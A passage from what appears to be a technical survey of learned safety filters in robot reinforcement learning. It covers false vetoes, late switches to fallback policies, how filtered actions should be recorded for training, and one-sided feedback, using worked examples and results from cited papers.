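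The new filter's statistical guarantee is weak at the settings used on the physical arm. With 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus the 17/T term from adaptive conformal inference. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, and they may not once the filter starts intervening. Cao and Bansal state that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

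Prediction error appears only after the model has been wrong, so it can't prevent a failure caused by the first wrong prediction. It also misses dangers that the latent doesn't represent, such as the hidden quantity in the example from *Latent Safety Filters*. And it can be large when nothing is going wrong. In the tomato task, it rose sharply when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, which was hard to predict but not a sign of failure.

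### The price of treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe

UNISafe's rule is most useful when data are scarce. In another driving task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 trajectories that avoided all danger and added different numbers of random ones, some of which ended in failure. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each critic.

| Random trajectories added | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
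| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

LatentSafe did no better than chance when the data contained no failures. With 500 random trajectories, the data covered the dangerous area well enough that the check for unfamiliar transitions made no difference.

The rule's main drawback is that it treats unfamiliar actions as failures, though they are often harmless. In the same driving task, the car could safely avoid the obstacle by leaving the mapped area, but the training data didn't cover the space outside. The filter would have treated this escape as a failure, so Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there, using the car's true position from the simulator. A robot in a real building has no simulator, so it can't use this method to identify which unfamiliar places are safe.

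The share of unfinished attempts also depends on the task policy. In the block-pulling task, UNISafe left 8% of attempts unfinished with the policy from reinforcement learning and 28% with the imitation policy. In Cao and Bansal's vase task, it repeatedly classified the robot's situation as unfamiliar and returned control to the safety policy until the robot stalled. An unfinished attempt is usually better than a broken vase, but the robot is useless if the filter makes it stall often enough.

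When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter worked normally. With larger visual changes, disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the fallback action, and a version of the filter with a halting rule stopped the robot so that a person could take over.

More data can make unfamiliar situations familiar. Hansen and Wang used their uncertainty signals to choose which data to collect, executing the movements for which the world model's predictions seemed least reliable. They adapted the model to new simulated environments with as few as 50 trajectories each. Failures in a simulator do no damage, but on a physical robot this strategy would require executing the kinds of actions that UNISafe is designed to block.

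## Late vetoes and unreliable fallback actions

A correct veto prevents harm only if the fallback action is safe from the robot's current state. A robot can brake safely two metres before a staircase, but not once a front wheel is over the edge. The benefit of a learned veto therefore depends on its timing and on the fallback action.

### States from which the fallback still works

A state is recoverable if starting the fallback there brings the robot to a safe resting state without a failure on the way. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a fallback that brakes, which avoids a collision only if the robot is far enough from the obstacle.

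FAITH, the filter for humanoid robots, uses a wider set of states. A state is feasible if at least one sequence of actions from there avoids failure. A robot too close to a wall to brake may still be able to swerve, so its state can be feasible without being recoverable by braking.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simple system where these limits are easy to calculate. An object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, and its acceleration can't exceed 1. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. From position 0.8, moving outwards at a speed of 0.5, it can stop at 0.925. At a speed of 0.7, it can't stop before 1.045, so a violation is certain even though the object is still within bounds. Of 4,096 starting states with randomly drawn positions and speeds, 350 were already infeasible.

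*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a filter that executes a proposed action only if the predicted next state is recoverable, and otherwise executes a fallback action.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it never fails. Any proposed action that passes the filter leads to another recoverable state. If the filter executes the fallback instead, the next state lies on the fallback's safe path to rest, so it is also recoverable. The same holds at every later step, so the robot stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

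This proof requires an exact test of recoverability and a fallback that behaves as predicted. One false pass can take the robot out of the recoverable set, and the proof gives no reason to expect it to return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the first requirement by accepting states that are recoverable with high probability. It bounds the total risk by adding up the failure probabilities permitted at each step.

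Testing the fallback after exactly one more step can also cause unnecessary vetoes. Suppose the delivery robot can't brake safely on a short wet ramp but can brake at the bottom. A one-step test would stop it from starting down the ramp. In their review of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues describe a method called gatekeeper, which tests several possible times for switching to the fallback. Gatekeeper would allow the robot down the ramp because it can switch to the fallback safely at the bottom.

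### How a low estimate delays the veto

Near the edge of the recoverable set, a small error in the risk estimate can leave the robot with no safe action. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a staircase at 1 m/s and makes a decision every 10 cm. Dust on the floor makes its stopping distance vary, so braking becomes riskier as the robot gets closer. The risk limit is 10%, braking is the safest action available, and the critic's risk estimates for driving on are 20% too low.

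| Distance to the stairs | Risk of braking now | Risk of driving on for 10 cm, then braking | Critic's estimate for driving on | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1% | 4% | 3.2% | Drive on |
| 50 cm | 4% | 12% | 9.6% | Drive on |
| 40 cm | 12% | 40% | 32% | Brake |

An exact critic would have triggered the brakes at 50 cm, where braking has a 4% risk. The flawed one triggers them at 40 cm, where braking has a 12% risk and every available action exceeds the risk limit. This veto comes one step too late, but it is still correct because driving on would be much worse.

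Slow hardware has the same effect. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm during a 0.1-second delay between the camera image and the brakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore lists enough lead time for sensing and switching among the requirements for a safe handover, along with rules for returning control afterwards.

Late vetoes come from optimistic errors, so a critic's training can penalise those errors more heavily. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) does this for a critic that predicts how much clearance a legged robot will keep from an obstacle while its recovery policy is in control. The method also prevents the critic from classifying a state as recoverable if the robot is already too close to the obstacle.

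### Detection errors and recovery errors

The filter makes a detection error when it fails to veto a hazardous action. A recovery error occurs when the filter vetoes the action but the fallback fails to prevent the harm. A better critic should reduce detection errors, but reducing recovery errors requires a better fallback or an earlier veto.

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often each kind occurred in Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy after a veto. They used six simulated domains, with ten training runs each:

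- Three were navigation tasks in which the agent knew its position.
- One was a maze that the agent saw only through camera images.
- In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of these it also had to avoid a moving arm.

They also made three training runs on a physical surgical robot, which had to guide its instrument past obstacles using an overhead camera.

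The main measure in Recovery RL was the number of successes during training divided by the number of safety violations, with 1 added to both. On this measure, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. But agents that behave very differently can get similar scores. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11.

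The table shows the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. The model-free version learned a recovery policy directly from the critic, and the model-based version planned its recovery with a learned model of the robot's motion.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting the block | 95% | 98% |
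| Lifting the block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

The other two navigation tasks had almost no violations. In most of the remaining tasks, the critic had usually detected the danger before the violation, but the recovery policy didn't prevent it. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time.

These shares probably overstate how often the recovery policy was at fault. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted a violation as a recovery error even if the critic had detected the danger too late. In the staircase example, a fall after braking at 40 cm would be counted as a brake failure, although the critic caused the delay. The share also depends on how often the recovery policy is in control, because a policy that acts most of the time will be in control during most violations.

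Thananjeyan and colleagues find the result encouraging because a robot that detects danger could ask a person for help if its recovery policy is poor. That works only if the alarm comes early enough for the person to act.

### Late switches in a balancing task

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) examined failures in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart had to reach chosen positions while balancing a pole. A mistake meant that the pole tilted too far or the cart left its track. One policy learned to reach the positions, and a safety policy trained beforehand took over when necessary.

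Critics estimated how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the cart and pole close to balance, using the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The safety policy took over when this estimate for its own next action rose above an upper threshold, or when other critics predicted that the system would come too close to its limits. It returned control when the estimate for the other policy's action fell below a lower threshold.

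The cart made no mistakes in any run when both thresholds were 30 steps, but it reached few of its goals. Raising both to 70 let it reach more goals but led to many mistakes. The best compromise was an upper threshold of 70 and a lower one of 30. The cart then reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method without a safety policy, and made at most 27 mistakes in a training run of 500,000 steps. For a simulated drone, equal thresholds were the safest, so the best rule for returning control depends on the system.

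With thresholds of 70 and 30, every CartPole mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the switch to it came too late. In a typical failed episode, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the safety policy was trained. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

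These failures may combine both kinds of error. The critics may have underestimated how long the safety policy would take to recover, and a better-trained safety policy might have recovered from the same states. Engineers with a simulator could check this by restarting the simulation from the moment of the switch with the best controller they have. The switch probably came too late if that controller also fails, whereas the fallback was inadequate if it succeeds.

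### When the veto and the fallback share a critic

Recovery RL uses the same critic to veto actions and to train the recovery policy. Suppose the delivery robot is 50 cm from the stairs and the critic correctly vetoes driving on. Braking has a true risk of 4%, and the critic estimates 5%. A sharp turn has a true risk of 30%, but the training data contain few sharp turns and the critic estimates 3%. The recovery policy chooses the turn because its estimated risk is lower, and the critic does not flag the turn as dangerous.

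This is the selection bias described earlier, but here it occurs in states where a mistake is most likely to cause harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduce it by training two critics and using the higher score, though both scores can be wrong in the same way.

Thananjeyan and colleagues' model-based recovery instead predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and chooses the one with the lowest total critic score over all its steps. In both block-lifting tasks, this version clearly outperformed the earlier methods and did much better than the model-free version. They suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. A single score that is too low has less influence on a total over many steps, which fits this explanation. But the two versions also used different thresholds in these tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

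Both the critic and the recovery policy need examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained them on 20,000 recorded transitions from the first block-lifting task, 363 of which contained violations. Recovery RL performed much worse without this pretraining. Keeping the pretraining but stopping all later updates to both components reduced performance much less. Performance was still good with only 1,000 recorded transitions, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate, but it declined with fewer. The experiment removed pretraining from both components at once, so it doesn't show which needed it more.

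FAITH's backup policy also learns from the critic that scores actions, but FAITH sometimes runs the backup policy during training and records what happens, so the critic can correct its scores for the actions that policy tends to choose. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these recordings with ordinary filtered ones, the average safety rate in the task with the moving object fell from 100% to 84%, though the result varied widely between the three training runs. In a simulated driving task, the rate fell from 100% to 98%.

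Running an untested fallback close to failure can damage a physical robot. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore train the fallback on recordings of a person steering the robot from near-failures back to safety. The fallback is still trained to choose actions with low predicted risk, but a second training term keeps its actions close to the person's. Their filter also vetoes an action when the critic has too little evidence to estimate its risk.

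Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a physical arm inserting a USB plug. SEVI had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods. It changes both the veto and the fallback, so this result doesn't show how much the human recordings contributed.

A fallback can also fail when no learned critic is involved. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a fixed recovery controller that took over whenever the robot left a region set by the designers. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simpler robot. Ant still fell 43 times less often during training than with a standard learning algorithm, partly because the designers set the region cautiously and most interventions came well before a fall.

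An unreliable fallback makes false vetoes more dangerous. If the delivery robot's fallback failed 8.7% of the time in the dry corridor, a false veto there would more than quadruple the risk, from 2% to 8.7%.

### When no action meets the limit

After a late veto or a strong push, every available action may exceed the risk limit. FAITH's filter, as mentioned earlier, then favours the action with the least predicted harm. It needs no separate rule for this case, because it always learns to choose the action a that minimises

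‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ × max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

Here Q is the predicted worst harm along the way, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. An action meets the learned limit if Q + δ is zero or less. If no action does, the second term is positive for every action, and λ makes predicted harm count for more than the size of the correction.

The chosen action's predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. Let a* be the action with the least predicted harm. The rule picks the action with the lowest sum of squared distance from a_proposed and λ times predicted harm, so λ times the extra predicted harm can't exceed ‖a* − a_proposed‖², which is at most D². In the task with the moving object, D is 2, so λ = 100 would limit the extra predicted harm to 0.04. The trained network only approximates this rule, and the bound applies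 to predicted harm, which can differ from actual harm.

From the 350 infeasible starts in that task, FAITH braked immediately and matched the average peak harm of an exact solution. But when Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum value of λ to a quarter, average peak harm more than doubled, and the object almost always left the permitted range, even from feasible starts.

The researchers also pushed a simulated humanoid robot near a protected region that represented a person. The robot stayed out of the region in 85.5% of episodes with FAITH, 84.5% with the best of the other filters and 21.5% without a filter. In the episodes where every method failed, FAITH reduced the average peak intrusion by about 40% compared with no filter and about 7% compared with the best alternative. After strong pushes, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the region. The researchers counted entering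 the region as harm, but not falling, so a different definition could have led to the opposite choice.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A fallback can avoid harm and still leave the robot unable to finish its task. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study this problem in vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They call an action a safe dead end if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely, even if another policy might still succeed from the same state.

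In the simplest case, their ideal rule multiplies the probability that the policy chooses an action by the probability that it will then complete the task safely. They give an example with four actions:

| Action | Probability under the policy | Chance of safe completion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe dead end | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor route | 7% | 25% | 1.9% |
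| Good route | 4% | 100% | 3.7% |

A filter that removes only the unsafe shortcut leaves the dead end as the most likely action. The ideal rule selects the good route, to which the policy assigns the lowest probability.

Calculating the chance of safe completion at every step would require simulating many possible futures, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses simple signs of trouble, such as recent collisions and repeated moves. It reviews an action only in certain cases, for example when the action repeats a move that has just failed, so it never examines a dead end that shows no such sign. In a review, it ranks up to 13 candidates. If none passes its checks, it executes the original action, even though that action triggered the review.

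Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on three kinds of simulated household task, each with two versions of the policy. Average safety cost was between 1.9% and 57.5% lower than with the unfiltered policy, and success rates fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. A method that considered only immediate safety reduced safety cost further, but its success rates were 3.5 to 20.3 points below the unfiltered policy's.

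The evidence that looking ahead caused the lower costs is weak. In a test that switched off only VICS-G's term for future prospects, the 95% confidence interval for the change in cost included zero in all six settings. The term may therefore have had no effect on cost, and the reductions may come from other parts of the method, such as avoiding moves that have just failed.

Another planned test compared VICS-G with and without information about how far the robot's last movement differed from the command. On 172 tasks with random errors in the robot's movements, average cost was 3.64 with this information and 4.03 without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.21 to +0.28, so the cost comparison was inconclusive.

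Another version simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, at most once per episode. The share of tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant either.

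## How vetoes change what the agent learns about its task

After a veto, the agent receives the reward for an action its policy didn't propose. If the delivery robot's policy proposes the corridor and the filter sends the robot on the detour instead, the parcel arrives late, and the training algorithm has to attribute the delay to one of the two actions.

Many algorithms learn from records that contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They use these records to train a task critic, which predicts total future reward, as a safety critic predicts future failure. They then adjust the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. Each record holds only one action, so the algorithm must store either the proposed action or the executed one.

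### Two consistent ways to record a veto

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. The environment approach treats the filter as part of the world, like a speed limiter built into the motor, and stores the action the policy proposed. The task critic learns what follows when the policy proposes an action, even if the filter makes the robot do something else. The learning algorithm needs no changes.

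The policy approach treats the filter as the last step of the policy and stores the executed action, so the task critic learns what happens when the robot carries out that action. The algorithm must then apply the filter every time it uses the policy, including when it picks the next action to compute a training target.

Let a be the proposed action, Φ(s, a) the action that the filter executes, and a′ the next proposal. The training targets are

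environment approach: Q(s, a) → r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

policy approach: Q(s, Φ(s, a)) → r + γ × Q(s′, Φ(s′, a′))

Here Q is the task critic's value and r is the reward. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both approaches, because the robot goes through the same sequence of proposal, filter, action and reward, and the approaches differ only in how they record it.

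The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Kushwaha and Biron's *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both recommend training the critic on the executed action. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the proposed action didn't produce the recorded next state. This mismatch is a problem if the critic is meant to estimate the value of carrying out an action, but the proposed action is the right one to store if the critic is meant to estimate the value of proposing it.

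### What happens when an algorithm mixes them

Suppose the delivery robot loses one point per time step until it delivers, so the corridor is worth −10 points and the detour −40. The filter has started falsely vetoing the dry corridor. After each veto, its fallback brakes the robot for one step, which leaves it at the junction. The task critic still values the corridor at −10 because of earlier trips.

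A mixed algorithm stores the executed action, but its policy chooses actions by the critic's value for what it proposes before filtering. After the veto, the algorithm records a one-point penalty for braking. The corridor's value stays at −10, so the policy keeps proposing the corridor, the filter keeps braking, and the robot never leaves the junction.

Under the environment approach, a veto lowers the corridor's estimated value. The robot loses one point for proposing the corridor and ends up where its best option still seems to be worth −10, so the corridor's new value is −11. If every update moves the value all the way to its target, each further veto lowers it by another point. After 31 vetoes the corridor's value is −41, and the policy chooses the detour. The policy approach also leads to the detour, because it gives a corridor proposal the value of braking, which falls with each veto.

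The safety critic must be trained on the executed action even when the task critic uses the proposed one. If the policy proposes to drive over the edge of a staircase and the filter brakes, recording the proposed action would make it look as if the robot drove over the edge without falling. A safety critic trained on such records would learn to let the robot drive over the edge. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore keep two datasets in Recovery RL. The task policy learns from proposed actions, while the safety critic and the recovery policy learn from executed ones.

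They call substituting the proposed action "relabeling", and they tested its effect on the first of their block-lifting tasks. Without relabeling, the task policy learned from executed actions but still chose among unfiltered proposals, and the robot rarely completed the task. This single-task result shows the harm of mixing the two approaches. The experiment didn't test the policy approach applied throughout, so it isn't evidence against the textbook's advice.

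### When many proposals lead to the same action

Even with consistent records, a veto can remove the information the policy needs to improve. Suppose the filter limits the robot to 1 m/s on a stretch of floor where the best speed is 0.8 m/s. Proposals of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 m/s all become 1 m/s and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Aliasing matters most for deterministic policies, which propose a single action in each state. Training shifts that action in whichever direction raises the task critic's value. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, a slightly lower or higher proposal has the same value, so training has no direction in which to shift the proposal and may never reach 0.8 m/s, which is better.

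In the environment approach, the task critic's values become flat beyond the limit. In the policy approach, the algorithm multiplies two slopes:

(change in executed action ÷ change in proposal) × (change in value ÷ change in executed action)

Beyond the limit, the first slope is exactly zero, so the product is zero even if the critic correctly gives slower driving a higher value. When an action has several components, such as speed and steering, moving it to the nearest permitted action removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the limit, so a robot that proposes too high a speed can still learn to steer. Where two limits meet, more of the signal is lost.

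Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy approach, where the slope is always zero. In the environment approach, the values are flat only if the critic is perfect, and an imperfect critic may still slope in a useful direction. They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, the two approaches did about equally well on the pendulum, but the environment approach was clearly better on the other three tasks, and several training runs with the policy approach failed to converge.

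The two approaches gave identical results with A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution. A2C's critic values only states, so it doesn't matter which action the record contains, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that every training update is the same under both approaches. The choice therefore matters only for some algorithms. The filters in these experiments used safe sets calculated from known models, so the results don't show how a learned filter's errors would affect training.

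### Training the policy to anticipate the filter

A common remedy for aliasing is to penalise the distance between the proposed and the executed action:

penalty = w × ‖a − Φ(s, a)‖²

where w is a weight. In the speed example, a proposal of 1.5 m/s costs 0.25w and one of 1.2 m/s costs 0.04w, so slower proposals are better again. The environment approach subtracts the penalty from the reward. The policy approach can add it directly to the policy's training loss, but this only pulls proposals as far as the limit, in this case 1 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate critic to predict the total of all future penalties, which can move proposals inside the permitted range.

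With TD3, the policy approach with the better of these two additions did at least as well on all four tasks as the environment approach with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, helped slightly with energy management, and slightly reduced performance on the navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method and task, which an engineer would have to find by trial and error.

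Ju and colleagues use a similar anticipation loss for a four-legged robot whose filter depends on a learned safety critic. The filter calculates each correction from a linear approximation around the proposed action. This approximation gets worse as the correction gets larger, so the filter is also more accurate when proposals need little correction.

None of these losses depends on whether the correction was justified. Suppose a learned filter wrongly limits the robot to 0.6 m/s where 1 m/s would be safe. Because the filter reduces every faster proposal to 0.6 m/s, those proposals all earn the same task reward and differ only in their penalty. Even a very small penalty weight will pull the policy down to 0.6 m/s, although 0.8 m/s would be safe and better. A false pass has no penalty because the filter executes the proposal unchanged.

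At the junction, a penalty can also keep the robot taking the detour after someone corrects the filter. If the fallback is to take the detour, proposing the corridor and proposing the detour have the same result, so without a penalty the policy isn't trained to prefer either. It may still propose the corridor now and then, and the robot will use the corridor once the filter is corrected. With a penalty, the policy learns to stop proposing the corridor.

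Ju and colleagues show how a filter can make unnecessary corrections. One version of their critic scores the next state predicted by a simulator with standard settings. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this version predicted a sharp drop in safety and the filter changed the robot's actions, even though the critic's score for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. This happened in a test after training, but during training the anticipation loss would have taught the policy to imitate such corrections. Ju and colleagues prefer a version that scores the action directly, which handled pushes better.

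Kushwaha and Biron report a case where the penalty seems to have caused most of the loss in reward. Their filter predicts the robot's motion with a learned linear model and adds a safety margin for the model's errors. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit. The model predicted the robot's motion poorly, and the filter was almost inactive. Yet the average reward per episode was 2,290, compared with 7,741 for an unfiltered algorithm. A robot that kept to the limit would normally lose some reward, but this one exceeded it on 83% of steps, compared with 98% for the unfiltered algorithm. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the lost reward to the penalty, which discouraged fast running even when the filter hardly changed the action.

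The same method worked well for a cart that had to balance a pole without leaving a short stretch of track. The learned model was very accurate, and the cart never left the permitted stretch in the final tests. The filtered agent earned as much reward as an unfiltered agent that broke the limit on 23% to 35% of steps. When the cart had to follow a moving target, the filter eventually corrected only about 0.02% of actions. An anticipation loss can therefore work very well when the filter is accurate.

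### When safety and task learning can be separated

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that safety filters don't inevitably limit how well an agent can eventually perform, despite their reputation for doing so. It uses the environment approach, in which the task policy learns only from reward while a filter checks every action during and after training.

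Their proof relies on the safe set, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. A safe action is one that is certain to keep the agent in this set. A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

1. It executes only safe actions.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It then makes three claims:

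- The agent never fails, even during training.
- Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter.
- The resulting policy, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The last claim holds because a policy that takes only safe actions never triggers a perfect filter, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy behaves safely once filtered, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best reward with the filter must therefore equal the best reward of any safe policy.

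The theorem requires safety to be certain, so it doesn't cover many practical filters, such as one with a 10% risk limit. The delivery robot has a 2% risk of falling in the dry corridor, so a perfect filter would always block the corridor. If the detour and every other option also carried some risk, the junction wouldn't belong to the safe set and the theorem wouldn't apply there.

Some simple algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action are guaranteed to converge, but algorithms that train neural networks usually aren't. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous. Action aliasing is compatible with the theorem because an optimal policy can exist even if training never reaches it.

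Oh and colleagues tested the principle on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. Depending on the task, a car had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both of their filters had a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a learned estimate of whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely.

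With the rollout-based filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task. With the value-based filter, it had some, but fewer than with SAC (a standard algorithm without a filter) or CPO (which limits average cost). The final reward with either filter matched or exceeded that of SAC and CPO. On the circle task, the reward was clearly higher with the rollout-based filter than with the value-based one.

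The value-based filter more closely resembles a learned veto, and its results show that a filter with errors can reduce violations without lowering the final reward on these tasks. However, violation counts reveal false passes but not false vetoes. False vetoes may explain part of the difference between the two filters on the circle task, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other causes.

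### What remains true with an imperfect filter

Learned filters don't meet the theorem's conditions, but some of its conclusions can survive. The table assumes that everything except the filter meets them.

| Problem with the filter | Does the agent stay safe? | Does learning still converge? | Is the result the best safe policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with false vetoes | Yes, if the fallback is safe | Yes | Only if the refused actions weren't needed |
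| Fixed, with false passes | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed, and it may be unsafe |
| Changes during training | Only if every version executes only safe actions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Learning still converges under any fixed filter, however inaccurate, because the same proposal in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. If the filter wrongly vetoes the corridor, the robot converges to the best policy the filter allows, which is to take the detour. Every delivery then takes 30 extra steps, and further training can't remove them.

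Theoretical convergence is a poor guide to how well a real algorithm learns when vetoes are frequent. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's training runs with Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, a stricter setting made the filter override 85% of actions. The average reward was about 26, compared with 2,607 at their usual setting. The robot exceeded its speed limit on only 6.7% of steps, but mainly because it had barely learned to walk. The method also used a penalty, so the overrides may not be the only cause of the poor learning.

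False passes undermine the separation between safety and task learning. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points, minus one point per step, and the filter wrongly allows the wet corridor, where the robot falls on 25% of trips. If a fall ends the episode after ten steps, the corridor earns 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 points on average. A risk-free detour of 40 steps earns 100 − 40 = 60, so a policy that learns only from reward chooses the corridor. A penalty of more than 20 points per fall would make it choose the detour, but the task policy would then be learning about safety, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

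If the filter changes during training, as it does when it adjusts its threshold to recent errors, the same proposal can have different outcomes at different times. Old records of proposals can therefore become outdated. Suppose the operators correct the safety critic and the filter now allows the dry corridor. A record of the robot proposing the corridor and staying at the junction no longer describes what would happen. A record of the robot braking and staying at the junction is still correct, because the brakes work as before.

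The policy approach can therefore keep its old records if it recalculates its targets with the current filter, but the environment approach has to discard or correct its old records. Kushwaha and Biron store both actions in every record, so either approach is possible. Recovery RL updates its safety critic and recovery policy throughout training, so its relabeled records can go out of date.

Relabeling also doesn't stop an inaccurate filter from allowing dangerous actions early in training. *RECREG* (2026) makes this criticism of Recovery RL and instead changes the task policy's training target to account for safety. It also trains a separate safe policy, and as that policy converges, the filter approaches the largest set of actions it can certify within the risk limit. If the filter eventually stops changing, the convergence argument can apply from then on.

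Another option is to change the filter only occasionally. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a method that keeps the current filter until a new one passes a certification test, so the task policy learns under a fixed filter between replacements. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that instead updates the filter continuously from new data. The agent then also has to explore beyond the actions the filter currently allows, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

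## Why wrong vetoes can persist when forbidden actions are never tried

An agent that takes only the actions its filter allows collects no evidence about the actions the filter refuses, a problem called one-sided feedback. When the filter allows a dangerous action (a false pass), the agent executes it, and some of those executions end in failures that the next round of training can use. When the filter refuses a safe action (a false veto), the agent executes the fallback instead, and the log records only how the fallback turned out. Retraining can therefore correct a false pass while leaving a false veto in place.

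Even a false pass gets corrected only if someone records the failure and the critic keeps learning. SQRL's critic doesn't learn while the policy learns a new task.

### A corridor closed by one fall

Suppose that the delivery robot's operators use a simple rule instead of a critic. They count the trips and falls in each corridor, and the filter refuses a corridor once falls make up 10% or more of its trips. In a corridor with a true risk of 2%, a fall on any of the first ten trips triggers the veto, because one fall in ten or fewer trips is a rate of at least 10%. The probability of this is

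1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Once the filter blocks the corridor, the count stops changing, so the veto is permanent. Bad luck after the tenth trip can also close the corridor, for example if the robot falls twice between trips 11 and 20. Including these later closures raises the total probability of a permanent veto to about 20%.

If a corridor has a true risk of 20% per trip, there is an 11% chance that the first ten trips include no falls. But the robot then keeps using the corridor, and the share of trips with a fall drifts towards 20%. On average, that share reaches 10% after another 10 to 18 trips, which include two to four falls.

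| | True risk 2% | True risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Allow | Refuse |
| Chance of a veto within ten trips | 18% | 89% |
| Chance of a veto eventually | 20% | 100% |

The operators could wait for 50 trips before judging a corridor. By then, a corridor with a 2% risk has only a 0.3% chance of having caused five or more falls, while a corridor with a 20% risk has caused ten on average.

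A false veto can also start out as a correct one. If a leaking pipe has made the corridor floor wet, the filter correctly vetoes the corridor. When someone repairs the pipe, the risk drops to 2%, but the robot keeps taking the detour. If a leak instead starts in a dry corridor that the robot uses, new falls will soon reveal the change.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed one-sided feedback in 2000 using the example of a learner that either tastes or throws away each apple it sees. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a safety filter, tasting corresponds to executing an action, so tasting a rotten apple is a false pass and throwing away a good one is a false veto.

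Their method starts with an algorithm designed for full feedback, where the learner sees every outcome. Suppose this algorithm makes at most M₊ false passes and M₋ false vetoes. The converted algorithm accepts every action that the original would accept. When the original would refuse an action, the converted one executes it anyway with probability √(M₋/T), where T is the total number of decisions. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a short proof that the expected number of mistakes is then at most

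M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The proof adds up three sources of mistakes:

- The original algorithm's own false passes number at most M₊.
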